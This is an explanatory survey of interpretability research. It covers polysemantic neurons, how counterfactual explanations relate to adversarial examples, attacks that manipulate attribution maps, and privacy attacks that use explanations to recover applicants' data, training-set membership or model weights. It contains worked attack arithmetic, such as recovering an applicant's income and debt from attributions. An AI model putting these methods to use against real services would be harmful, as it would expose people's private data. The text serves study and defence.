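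A well-known neuron in an image classifier responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Cammarata found that the two share a pointed, V-shaped contour, and that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames. In a language model, a neuron responds to "iy", then to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". Cammarata proposes that a neuron starts with one pattern and adds related ones during training, so its uses can look unrelated to someone who sees only a few of them.

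Cammarata also audited neurons in Qwen3-32B, a language model with public weights, counting positive and negative activations separately. In this preliminary audit, about 90% had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In an older model, GPT-2 XL, about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata led had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

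Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the example neurons still look polysemantic. The percentages depend heavily on this definition. If "pointed shapes" counts as a single meaning, the cat and car neuron qualifies, but that neuron alone still can't show whether an image contains a cat. Nanda also doubts that interpretable neurons would fully explain a network, because what a neuron does can depend on which others are active with it.

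Other research suggests that individual neurons are more useful for interpretability than researchers had assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's MLP neurons describe its computation about as sparsely as SAE features do, and they used these neurons to trace circuits.

If these findings hold, polysemantic neurons are a smaller obstacle to understanding networks than the superposition hypothesis implies. This weakens the case for superposition as a shared cause, because networks with mostly readable neurons would be hard to understand for some other reason, such as the number of neurons and the ways they combine.

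Feature directions may still overlap despite these findings. Suppose 50 neurons each mainly represent one feature, but each also adds a tenth of its activation to the direction that later layers read as a separate target feature. An attacker who raises each activation by 0.05 shifts the target by 0.25. An audit that looks for each neuron's main feature would probably label each one a single-feature neuron, and can easily miss the small contributions that make this attack work.

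Some overlap is also unavoidable in a language model. The 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL all add their outputs to a running total with 1,600 dimensions, so at most 1,600 of their output directions can be perpendicular to one another, even if every neuron has a clear meaning. Stevinson and colleagues point to the same shortage of dimensions at the output of Llama 3 8B, which has to score more than 128,000 tokens using 4,096 dimensions.

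## What small input changes do to predictions and to explanations

The search for an adversarial example closely resembles the search for a counterfactual explanation. The refused applicant has an income of 0.2 and a debt of 0.9, and the nearest point on the lender's decision boundary is an income of 0.4 and a debt of 0.8. The lender can recommend figures just past that point as advice, but an applicant who reports those figures without earning more or owing less is attacking the model.

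### One search with two names

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, writes both searches as one optimisation problem. Each looks for the altered input x′ that minimises

d(x, x′) + λ × d′(f(x′), y)

where x is the original input, f is the model, y is the desired output, d and d′ measure distance, and λ sets how much reaching the desired output matters compared with staying close.

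Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out the solution for linear scores. The smallest change that reaches the boundary is

(m / ‖w‖²) × w

where w is the list of weights, ‖w‖ is its length and m is the amount by which the score has to rise. For the refused applicant, m is 0.5 and ‖w‖² is 2² + 1² = 5. The change is therefore 0.1 × (2, −1), which raises income by 0.2 and lowers debt by 0.1. The counterfactual method of Wachter and colleagues approaches this answer as its penalty on distance shrinks, and one step of DeepFool, a standard adversarial attack, gives it exactly.

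Pawelczyk and colleagues also ran two counterfactual methods and three attacks on records of people's incomes and of criminal defendants, then ranked the features by how much each method changed them. Some methods follow the model's gradient, and others use a generative model to keep the altered input realistic. Within each group, the rankings from counterfactual methods and attacks had average correlations of 0.90 to 1.00. Across the groups, most were between 0.63 and 0.86. The rankings therefore depended more on the search technique than on whether people call its result an explanation or an attack. However, the comparison let every feature change, including age and race, which counterfactual tools often hold fixed, so the overlap is probably smaller in practice.

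### What separates advice from an attack

Purpose is the most obvious difference between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples, but it doesn't separate them. Freiesleben points out that an applicant may want a counterfactual to deceive the lender, and a developer may study adversarial examples to understand a model. Whether the person can act on the change doesn't separate them either. In one of Freiesleben's examples, a bank would approve an applicant if they earned €5,000 more a year and had one loan fewer, or if they falsely claimed to own two more pets. The claim about pets is the attack, even though it is much easier to carry out.

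Wachter and colleagues described an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name", but suggested that adversarial examples are often unrealistic inputs. Many altered images may be unrealistic, but an income of 0.4 with a debt of 0.8 is ordinary. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that adversarial examples and counterfactuals are formally equivalent and differ only in meaning. People can describe a change of income in words, but not a change to thousands of pixels. Freiesleben replies that researchers also attack models that use meaningful features such as income, and that others have produced useful counterfactuals for images.

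According to Freiesleben, the main difference is that an adversarial example must make the model err, while a counterfactual need not. A classifier of handwritten digits that is always right would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, because if it labeled a slightly altered 3 as a 9, the altered image really would be a 9. A less important difference is that an adversarial example only has to be close enough to the original input, whereas a counterfactual must be the closest input with a different output. Otherwise, a lender's recommendation could include an unnecessary change, such as a different gender, and the applicant would wrongly conclude that gender had mattered.

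The true answer is the best of these criteria, but the lender can't determine it from the two figures alone. An applicant who gets a raise and pays off debt until the figures are 0.4 and 0.8 may have become able to repay, while one who reaches the same figures by moving a balance between accounts for a day has not, yet the model receives identical inputs. Freiesleben suggests defining adversarial examples causally, as small changes to features that affect the model's output but not the real outcome, and concedes that the necessary causal models are extremely hard to obtain. Without them, a lender that gives out counterfactuals has good reason to verify the figures applicants report.

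Advice can also fail without deception, because by the time the applicant has raised their income, they may be several years older or the lender may be using a different model.

### Searching for a confident approval

Another weakness of the nearest counterfactual is that it is ambiguous. At an income of 0.4 and a debt of 0.8, the probability of repayment is 0.5, so if the model is calibrated, about half of the people to whom it gives this probability default. In *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, Schut, Costabello and colleagues (2021) propose that a counterfactual should be realistic and unambiguous, and they use the model's uncertainty to find one that is both.

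They call an input x′ realistic if it is likely among members of the desired class y′. By Bayes' rule, that likelihood is proportional to

p(y′ | x′) × p(x′)

The classifier already estimates the first factor. The second, how common the input is, usually requires a separate generative model to estimate. Schut and colleagues use epistemic uncertainty as a substitute, because the models in an ensemble tend to agree near the training data and disagree far from it. Low aleatoric uncertainty means the input doesn't lie between two classes.

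Searching until an ensemble's average probability of repayment reaches 0.9 accounts for both kinds of uncertainty. The search continues if two models disagree, giving 0.99 and 0.51, or if both give 0.6 and the case is unclear, because neither pair averages 0.9. For the refused applicant, the nearest point at which the lender's model gives 90% is an income of 1.28 and a debt of 0.36. This is more than five times as far away as the boundary, so the advice is safer but much harder to follow.

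Schut and colleagues adapted their search from an adversarial attack and compared the two on handwritten digits, tumour measurements and Boston house prices. They trained one network to reconstruct members of the desired class and another to reconstruct members of the original class, then divided the first network's error on the altered inputs by the second's. A ratio below 1 means the altered input looks more like the desired class than the original one. The ratios on the three datasets were 0.98, 0.89 and 0.85 for their method, and 1.11, 1.06 and 1.50 for the attack. Their method's more realistic inputs required changes two to nearly three times as large as the attack's.

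Low uncertainty does not guarantee that an input is realistic, as Antorán and colleagues showed with a noise-like image of a digit. Schut and colleagues' counterfactuals became more realistic with adversarial training and with ensembles of up to ten models, which suggests that the quality of the uncertainty estimate limits how well the method works. The method also can't detect dishonesty. If an applicant falsely reported an income of 1.28 and a debt of 0.36, the model would confidently approve the loan.

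### Changes that alter only the explanation

Small input changes can also alter a prediction's explanation without changing the prediction. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for changes that would disrupt an image classifier's attribution map without changing the predicted class. They used 512 correctly classified photographs and three attribution methods: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those for a reference image.

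Randomly raising or lowering every pixel value by 8, on a scale of 0 to 255, left on average less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels in the top 1,000. Deliberate attacks of the same size disrupted the rankings far more. In one example, the region that mattered most for the label "trailer truck" moved from the truck to a cloud above it. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

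The result for random changes overstates the visible difference, because neighbouring pixels can swap ranks without changing what a viewer notices. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random changes left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. They also attacked explanations that list the training images with the most influence on a prediction. For a network that distinguishes roses from sunflowers, changing each pixel value by up to 8 replaced an average of three of the five most influential images.

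Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can even choose the new explanation. Their attack minimises

‖h(x′) − t‖² + γ × ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where h(x′) is the explanation of the altered image, t is the explanation the attacker wants, g is the network's output and γ sets the importance of leaving that output unchanged. With barely visible changes, they gave a picture of a dog the attribution map of a cat. The attack worked on six explanation methods and four network designs, and in the main test, with 100 images per method, the predicted class never changed. Model owners can also make explanations misleading on purpose, as Sarpong and Commey note, so a reassuring explanation is weak evidence that a model is sound.

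### Why gradients can swing

Dombrowski and colleagues trace the problem to curvature. The inputs that give a network the same output form a surface, or a line if there are only two features, and the gradient is always perpendicular to it. An attacker can move the input along this surface without changing the output. The gradient keeps its direction where the surface is flat but turns where it bends sharply.

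Suppose a line of constant output curves like a circle of radius 0.1. Moving 0.1 along it turns the gradient by 57 degrees, while the same move on a circle of radius 10 turns it by 0.6 degrees. Dombrowski and colleagues proved a general version of this for smooth networks. When the input moves along a surface of constant output, the gradient, rescaled to length 1, changes by at most the surface's largest curvature multiplied by the distance moved.

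The lender's model is immune because its lines of equal score are straight. The gradient of the score is (2, −1) for every applicant. The gradient of the probability changes in length from one applicant to another, but not in direction. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derived a bound for models of this form, which pass a weighted sum through a curve H:

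change in gradient ≤ max |H″| × ‖w‖² × distance moved

The second derivative, H″, measures how sharply the curve bends, and for the logistic function it never exceeds 0.096. Moving the applicant a distance of 0.224 to the boundary can therefore change the gradient by at most 0.096 × 5 × 0.224 = 0.108. The actual change is 0.034.

Sarpong and Commey explain that the output of a network built from ReLU units is made of linear pieces, so the gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the border. Suppose another lender scores applicants by the lower of their income and savings, a rule that a small ReLU network can compute. An applicant with an income of 0.30 and savings of 0.31 scores 0.30, and the gradient is nonzero only for income. If the income rises to 0.32, the score rises only to 0.31, but the gradient is now nonzero only for savings.

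Gradient-based explanations can change more when the input has many features. Ghorbani and colleagues studied a model that passes a weighted sum of its features through a nonlinear function. They showed that if each feature can change by a fixed amount, the worst such change alters the gradient in proportion to the sum of the absolute weights. If all the weights are equal and the weight vector has Euclidean length 1, that sum is 1.4 for two features and 388 for the 150,528 values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

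Ghorbani and colleagues also found that, in deep networks, the direction of input change that most alters the explanation tends to be roughly perpendicular to the one that most alters the prediction. Protecting a network's predictions therefore does not automatically protect its explanations.

### Smoothing the explainer or the network

The cheapest remedy smooths only the explainer. Dombrowski and colleagues compute the explanation from a copy of the network in which softplus replaces each ReLU:

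(1/β) × ln(1 + e^(βx))

Softplus rounds off the kink in ReLU, and a smaller β rounds it more. The original network still makes the predictions. A β of about 1 worked well in tests. It recovered the original explanations from attacked images, and attacks aimed at the smoothed explanations were much less successful. Smoothing with softplus takes one gradient calculation per explanation. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, gave similar protection but typically needs 10 to 50 calculations.

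Smoothing can make an explanation less faithful. For the lender that uses the lower of income and savings, a β of 1 gives each feature about half the credit on both sides of the kink, which is a fair summary of that neighbourhood. But for an applicant with an income of 0.30 and savings of 1.30, the smoothed explanation still gives savings 27% of the credit, even though they would have to fall by a full standard deviation before they affected the score.

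Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, compared this kind of smoothing with remedies applied during training. They attacked gradient explanations and measured how far the direction of the gradient turned, on a scale from 0 to about 2. The results for ResNet-50, an image classifier, on photographs in ten classes were:

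| Remedy | Accuracy | Sensitivity of explanations | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 0.61 | Standard |
| Softplus replaces ReLU after training | 10% | 0.00 | Standard |
| Softplus from the start | 75% | 0.10 | Standard |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | Longer |
| Penalty on large input gradients | 84% | 0.11 | About four times as long |
| Higher learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | Standard |

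An accuracy of 10% is no better than guessing, so the network smoothed after training could no longer recognise the photographs. Dombrowski and colleagues avoid this loss of accuracy by using the original network for predictions, but they still take their explanations from the smoothed one. If the smoothing is strong enough to destroy the network's ability, a stable explanation of the smoothed network helps little in understanding the original.

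The other remedies avoid this mismatch because the same network produces both the prediction and the explanation. Penalising large gradients worked well but was slow. Mehrpanah and colleagues recommend a higher learning rate, which means larger training steps. These tend to steer training away from weights where the loss curves sharply. The researchers proved, under idealised assumptions, that this also reduces curvature with respect to the input.

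The gain was smaller for a vision transformer, whose sensitivity was only 0.11 without any remedy and 0.07 with a higher learning rate. The benefit often did not extend to explanations based on attention, the weights a transformer uses to combine parts of its input. A higher learning rate could make those explanations less stable. All the networks were trained from scratch on small datasets, so the results may not hold for large pretrained models.

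Adversarial training has less consistent effects. Bhusal and colleagues found that it made gradient maps more stable under random noise, but that the maps changed more relative to the change in the network's output. On the same ten classes of photographs, this ratio rose from 2.74 to 2.88. Part of the increase may be arithmetic, because adversarial training makes outputs change less and the measure divides by that change. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 96.3% to 70.8%, much worse than in the table. Adding a step that blurs the network's internal feature maps lowered the ratio to 2.77 but also reduced accuracy to 66.6%. In a study with 65 participants, people rated the explanations from the blurred network as more trustworthy, though such ratings don't measure whether they understood the network better.

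### Certified explanations

The remedies so far have withstood particular attacks, and a stronger one might still succeed. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, offer a guarantee for individual pixels. Their method has three steps:

1. Make 100 copies of the image with random noise and compute an explanation for each.
2. In each explanation, mark every pixel according to whether it ranks in the top K%.
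3. Certify a pixel's mark if a statistical test shows that it would be the same in more than 75% of noisy copies. Otherwise, leave the pixel undecided.

If the noise has standard deviation σ, a change to the image with a total length below σ × Φ⁻¹(0.75) cannot alter a certified mark. The value of Φ⁻¹(0.75) is 0.674, which a standard normal variable stays below 75% of the time. With σ = 0.15, the guarantee covers changes up to a length of 0.10 and holds with 99.9% confidence.

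The certified limit is very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 8/255, as in the attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues, gives a change with a total length of about 12, roughly 120 times the limit. The guarantee applies to a combined explanation based on the noisy copies, and this may differ from the explanation of the original image.

Anani and colleagues tested 12 explanation methods on five image classifiers. They could certify almost nothing in the pixel-level maps from plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. The best results came from RISE, which hides random parts of the image, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network. Maps computed at the network's last layer are coarser and were generally easier to certify.

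At that layer, gradient maps for one of the classifiers had some of the highest certification rates, but only because they showed nearly the same grid pattern for every image. When the researchers combined four photographs of different classes into one picture, these maps identified the right photograph no better than chance.

### When an explanation should change

A lender that told every refused applicant "your debt was too high" would also give perfectly stable explanations. Stability is useful only when the model treats the inputs the same way. Under the rule that takes the lower of income and savings, an applicant with an income of 0.30 and savings of 0.31 can raise their score by earning more. Once their income reaches 0.32, earning more makes no difference, so an explanation that stayed the same would be wrong in at least one of these cases.

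Ghorbani and colleagues say that in their own attacks the network was fragile, and that the gradient maps correctly measured its sensitivity at both the original and the altered image. When an explanation changes, a user can test it by altering the old and new top features separately and watching the output. If the output now responds mainly to the new feature, the model's behaviour has changed and the explanation should have changed too. If not, the fault lies in the explanation method, perhaps because of random sampling, and smoothing or a larger sample may help.

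This distinction matters to a doctor who uses an attribution map to decide where to take a biopsy. If the model relies on different regions in two scans that look identical, the doctor has reason to distrust it, and smoothing the explanation would hide the inconsistency. Retraining the model to reduce its curvature might remove the inconsistency, which would make the explanation both stable and faithful.

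## What explanations reveal about training data, users and models

Even a stable and faithful explanation can leak information about the person whose case it explains, the people whose records trained the model, or the model itself. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) compares 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. Thirteen tried to copy a model, nine tried to identify training records, and four tried to reconstruct an input or one of its hidden attributes (one study had two of these aims). Almost all the studies used tabular data or images, so researchers know much less about text.

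### What the explanation adds

An attacker who succeeds with an explanation might have succeeded without it. Marginal leakage is what the attacker gains from the explanation beyond the prediction alone. Oksuz and colleagues write it as

M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

where M measures the success of attack A, o is the model's prediction, e is the explanation, K is what the attacker already knows and Q is the number of queries the attacker can send.

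Suppose a stranger knows the lender's weights and learns that the model gave someone a probability of 0.378. The score must be −0.5, so the person's debt must equal 2 × income + 0.5. For example, the person could have an income of 0 and a debt of 0.5, or an income of 1 and a debt of 2.5. The prediction alone narrows the possible pairs of income and debt to a line, so only what the explanation reveals beyond that counts as marginal leakage.

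Few studies isolate this difference. A new attack often combines the explanation with a better search method or more queries, so its improvement over older attacks has several causes.

### How attackers get explanations

Oksuz and colleagues distinguish five routes:

| Route | How the attacker gets the explanation | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Release by the service | The service returns it in answer to the attacker's query | An applicant asks why the lender refused them |
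| Derivation by the attacker | The attacker computes it from predictions or from a copy of the model | Someone runs LIME on the lender's online loan calculator |
| Secondary disclosure | Someone shares, leaks or steals an explanation written for another person | An applicant posts a refusal letter online |
| Privileged access | The attacker uses information from training or debugging | An employee measures how much each past record influenced the model |
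| Released global explanation | The owner publishes a simple imitation of the whole model | The lender publishes a decision tree that summarises its rules |

An attacker could still use the second route against a lender that stopped giving explanations, because LIME needs only predictions. For an attacker who can send thousands of queries, an official explanation may reveal little new information and mainly save effort. With secondary disclosure, the attacker and the person exposed are different people, and limiting queries does not stop the attacker from reading a letter that is already online.

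### The person whose case is explained

Because the reference is the average applicant, whose figures are both 0, anyone who knows the weights can recover the refused applicant's figures by dividing the attributions of +0.4 and −0.9 by them:

income = 0.4 / 2 = 0.2

debt = −0.9 / −1 = 0.9

The explanation has narrowed the line of possibilities to one point, the applicant's private data. The weights need not be public, because another applicant could work them out from their own figures and attributions. Using a different reference point offers no protection if the attacker knows it. Against the approved applicant with an income of 0.8, income's share was −1.2, so the attacker can calculate −1.2 / 2 + 0.8 and again get the applicant's income of 0.2.

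Attributions of the probability, +0.094 and −0.216, reveal just as much, although they look harder to reverse. Their sum determines the score. For a given score, the difference between them always rises with income, so only one pair of input values fits. Sampling error affects the result only slightly. When SHAP used 100 reference records, income's share had a standard deviation of 0.2, which leads to an error of about 0.1 in the recovered income. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Toma and Kikuchi showed that exact Shapley values always allow exact recovery when the model is a linear regression.

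Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, tested how far this extends to more complicated models. They trained models on public datasets and obtained Shapley values from Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and an IBM toolkit. They estimate that an attribution reveals

½ × log₂(V / N)

bits about its feature, where V is the variance of the attribution across people and N is the part of that variance due to sampling error. For the lender's income attribution, V is about 4.04 and N is 0.04, which gives 3.3 bits, enough to place an applicant in one of about ten income bands. A useful attribution has to vary by more than its sampling error, so on this argument it always reveals something about the feature.

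Luo and colleagues considered two attackers. The first has data on similar people and trains a model to reconstruct inputs from attributions. With 100 queries, this attacker's estimates had an average error of about 10% of a feature's range. The second has no such data. It sends random inputs to the service and estimates a feature only if inputs with similar attributions for that feature also have similar values. With 100 queries, this attacker could estimate 28% to 95% of features, depending on the model and dataset, with an average error of about 14%.

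For a neural network trained on census records, the attacker with data had an average error of 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1, versus 0.193 for guessing from typical values. This comparison does not measure how much the explanation reveals beyond the prediction, because the guesser did not see the prediction, though a single probability could hardly determine 14 features. The same attack had an error of 0.153 with DeepLIFT and 0.188 with LIME, which is barely better than guessing. Luo and colleagues designed the attack for Shapley values, so the LIME result does not show that LIME is safe.

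Explanations tend to leak the most about the features that matter most to the model. On credit card data, the attack error was 0.064 for a feature closely correlated with the model's output and 0.281 for one that was barely correlated with it. Moderate dropout, a training technique that smooths a network, made the attacks more accurate. Smoothing a network to stabilise its explanations could have the same effect.

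Luo and colleagues later withdrew a theorem that had motivated the attacks, because its proof contained an error. The evidence for the attacks on complicated models is therefore mainly experimental. Some explanation tools also print a person's inputs next to the attributions, so a leaked report reveals those inputs without any attack.

### Attributes the model never received

A lender might leave race and sex out of its model to protect applicants. In *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, Duddu and Boutet (2022) tested whether attributions reveal them anyway. They trained a classifier to predict race or sex from a person's attributions, using census records and data on criminal defendants, law students and credit card customers. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of positive guesses that are right) and recall (the share of actual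 positives found).

They compared their results with an earlier attack that used only predictions. Averaged over the four datasets and, for explanations, over four attribution methods, the F1 scores were:

| Did the model receive race and sex? | Race, from explanations | Race, from predictions | Sex, from explanations | Sex, from predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
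| No | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Duddu and Boutet conclude that explanations are the stronger source of leakage whether or not the model received the attributes, and Oksuz and colleagues repeat this. The averages support this conclusion only when the model received the attributes, because the marginal leakage was close to zero when it did not.

The scores are also less impressive than they look. If 60% of people belong to the group coded as positive, guessing "positive" for everyone gives an F1 of 0.75. The attack that inferred sex in the credit card data had a precision of about 0.6 and an F1 of 0.72 to 0.74, so it may have done no better than such guessing.

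Duddu and Boutet argue that the model had memorised private information, because race and sex correlated only weakly with the other features. But a model can't memorise an attribute it never received. Anything the attack recovers must come from combinations of other features, which can predict an attribute even when each feature correlates with it only weakly. Much of this inference may therefore rely on population patterns, which Strobel and Shokri exclude from their definition of a privacy violation.

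### People in the training data

Membership inference works partly because training tends to push a model's decision boundary away from the training records, which makes the model more confident about them. When a model is confident, small changes to the input barely change its output, so the gradient is small.

For the refused applicant, the gradient of the probability is 0.470 for income and −0.235 for debt. For an applicant with a score of −3, far from the decision boundary, it is 0.090 and −0.045, so the variance across the two features is 27 times smaller. An attacker can therefore treat low variance as a sign that the model is confident, and that confidence as a sign that the applicant was in the training data. Strobel and Shokri describe large attributions as a substitute for uncertainty when the attacker cannot observe it directly.

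The distance to a counterfactual can similarly reveal whether a record was in the training data. If training has pushed the boundary away from a record, the nearest input with a different outcome will be further away. An attacker would learn little this way from the lender's two-weight model, because its straight boundary cannot bend around individual borrowers as a large network's boundary can.

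*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) tested an attack that uses the variance of a record's attributions to infer whether the record was in the training data. The tests covered six datasets, and half the records in each test were training records, so guessing would be right half the time. With gradient attributions, the attack worked on shopping records with 600 features and hospital stays with 6,170. It did little or no better than guessing on census records, records of diabetic patients and two sets of images.

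Overfitting explains part of this pattern. The census model was 85% accurate on both training and new records, which suggests that it had memorised little. The hospital-stay model was 98% accurate on training records and 52% on new ones. But one image classifier had an even larger gap, 97% against 29%, and the attack still failed because gradients vary so much between images. In tests on artificial data, the size of the gradient had almost no relation to membership when the data had fewer than about 100 features.

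An attacker who knows the true outcomes may not need explanations. If the attacker guessed that a hospital stay was in the training data whenever the model predicted its outcome correctly, the guess would be right for 98% of the stays in the training data and 48% of the others, or 73% overall. Shokri and colleagues also found that combining explanations, predictions and losses worked no better than using the most informative of the three. Explanations therefore help an attacker most when a service returns only a decision and an explanation, without the model's confidence.

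Explanations that include training records reveal part of the training set directly. Shokri and colleagues also studied a method that explains a prediction by listing the training records that influenced it most. When the model makes a prediction for a training record, the explanation often lists that same record, which proves that it was in the training set. For data with many features, repeated queries recovered almost the entire training set. Unusual records tend to have more influence, so people from minority groups were more exposed.

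In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022) tested an attack based on the distance between a person's data and a counterfactual. The attacker sees one counterfactual per person and doesn't need the true outcome or the model's loss. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the attack reached an AUROC of 0.679 on home-equity loan applications with one method of generating counterfactuals, but stayed close to chance in several tests on census and diabetes data.

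On the home-equity data, the attack could identify 5.13% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members, a risk that is not visible in the average. With 1,000 people in each group, it would flag about 51 members and 10 non-members, so about five out of six people flagged would be members. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that their attacks did best on overfitted models and data with many features, where they outperformed attacks based on the model's loss, so the distance can contain information that the loss does not.

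Liu and colleagues, in work reviewed by Oksuz and colleagues, used explanations more indirectly. Their attack alters the parts of an image that an explanation ranks as most or least important and measures how the model's confidence changes. On a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the attack's AUROC was 0.915 to 0.931 across seven explanation methods. However, a version that altered image segments without using explanations also did much better than older attacks. Much of the success therefore came from repeatedly testing the model.

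### Membership from a single explanation

*XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) reduces the attack to one explanation request per person. The service returns only a decision and an explanation, from which the attacker estimates the person's distance to the decision boundary. For a counterfactual, the estimate is the size of the change. For LIME, it is the distance to the boundary of LIME's linear approximation of the model. Near the refused applicant, LIME's slopes would be close to the gradient, which has length 0.525, and the probability would have to rise by 0.122 to reach 0.5. Dividing 0.122 by 0.525 gives a distance of about 0.23, close to the true 0.224.

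The table shows the share of people whom the attack correctly classified as members or non-members. NICE, Wachter and Growing Spheres are methods for finding counterfactuals.

| Explanation | Shopping records | Hospital stays | Location records |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 85% | 64% | 71% |
| NICE | 84.8% | 62.7% | 74.0% |
| Wachter | 92.1% | 76.3% | 79.5% |
| Growing Spheres | 95.0% | 82.0% | 80.2% |

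On census records, membership inference using the three counterfactual methods scored 49% to 51%, which is no better than chance. On shopping records, Growing Spheres found a counterfactual for 98.9% of non-members but only 88.7% of members, so a failed search was some evidence of membership.

The attacker first needs about 30 records whose membership in the training data is already known, perhaps from a leak. The attacker uses these to set the cut-off distance and to learn whether members lie further from the boundary or closer to it, which varied between datasets. Many outsiders would not have such records. Hamdache and colleagues report average success, which does not show how many members an attacker could identify while wrongly labelling very few other people as members.

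The failure of one attack is weak evidence that an explanation is safe. Shokri and colleagues found that the variance of LIME's attributions revealed nothing about membership, and suspected that methods of this kind were safe. But their LIME test was small, and the gradient attack on shopping records also failed in the same small setting. Hamdache and colleagues later calculated a different quantity from LIME's output and found substantial leakage on similar data.

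How much extra information an explanation leaks depends on how many queries an attacker can make. An attacker who sees only the model's decisions can also estimate an input's distance to the decision boundary, by changing the input until the decision changes. According to Hamdache and colleagues, one such attack needs about 2,500 queries per person to match the best attack based on confidence scores. A single explanation provides similar information immediately, which matters if the service limits queries.

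Published global explanations can also leak information about training data. Oksuz and colleagues cite work by Naretto and colleagues in which a simple model that imitated a whole model revealed more about which records were in the training data than the original did. Counterfactual explanations also raised the accuracy of an attack on brain recordings from 58% to 77%. *DeepLeak* (2026) extends the evidence to 15 explanation methods.

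### The model itself

Explanations can also help someone copy a model. The gradient of the lender's score is its list of weights, (2, −1), so one gradient reveals the model except for its constant term. One nearest counterfactual is enough to reveal the decision rule. The change from (0.2, 0.9) to (0.4, 0.8) is (0.2, −0.1), which has the same direction as the weights, and the boundary passes through the second point at a right angle to that change. An applicant who has both points could predict every decision the lender will make, but not the exact probabilities.

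Milli and colleagues (2019) studied larger models in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the copy that Milli's team made of a handwritten-digit classifier reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, but needed 1,000 queries when they returned only labels. A label for one of ten digits carries at most 3.3 bits, whereas a gradient contains a number for every pixel.

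Milli and colleagues studied how many queries it takes to reconstruct a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of h ReLU units. They showed that, under certain assumptions, the number grows in proportion to h × log h if each query returns a gradient. It grows at least in proportion to d × h if each query returns only a label, so gradients help more when the network has more inputs. Gradients also reduced the number of queries about tenfold for two much larger image classifiers.

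Counterfactual explanations help an attacker copy a model because they show where its decision boundary lies. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) trained a copy on pairs of inputs with different outcomes. Oksuz and colleagues report that, with 1,000 queries on census data, the copy agreed with the original on about 93% of cases. The attacker knew how each feature was distributed but not how the features were related. Agreement should be compared with a baseline, because a copy that refuses every applicant would agree 80% of the time with a lender that refuses 80% of them.

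In a later attack, Khouna and colleagues used the closest possible counterfactuals to recover decision trees exactly, often with far fewer queries than an older method.

Copying a model mainly threatens a trade secret. If a competitor reconstructs the lender's two weights, the lender may lose an advantage, but no borrower's record becomes public. About half of the studies that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed concern this kind of attack, so there is less evidence of harm to individuals than the size of the literature suggests. Shokri and colleagues regard copying as unavoidable for any model that people can query, and leakage of training data as an undesirable side effect. Explanations are also meant to disclose something about the model, since an applicant can't contest a rule without learning something about it.

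One kind of harm can still lead to the other. Someone who has copied the lender's weights can use them to recover other applicants' figures from leaked attributions. An attacker can also use a copied model to prepare further attacks without sending suspicious queries to the original.

### Whether better explanations leak more

Better explanations do not necessarily leak more, although several results suggest that they do. Raw gradients made models much easier to copy, and offering several counterfactuals made copying easier still. Receiving a separate attribution map for each class helped attackers reconstruct images.

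Shokri and colleagues argue for the same conclusion. If a model has memorised its training records, a faithful explanation should reflect this. LIME and SmoothGrad query the model on altered inputs that may not resemble real data, so their apparent safety might be a sign that they describe the model badly.

Better explanations do not always leak more. Growing Spheres leaked more than NICE, even though NICE found a valid counterfactual for every person and Growing Spheres sometimes failed to. Gradients faithfully measure an image classifier's sensitivity, but their variance did not reveal whether an image was in the training data. In experiments by Miura and colleagues, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped attackers copy models on two image datasets but worked less well on a third.

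A "better" explanation can be more faithful, more detailed or more useful to its reader, and these qualities can vary separately. An attacker benefits only from some kinds of detail. If a lender's letter gives debt as the main reason for a decision, instead of listing attributions to ten decimal places, the applicant may understand the decision just as well, while someone who steals the letter learns far less.

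Oksuz and colleagues therefore support only the claim that more detail increases the risk if it preserves the information a particular attack needs. The definition of marginal leakage adds the condition that the attacker could not easily have obtained that information another way.

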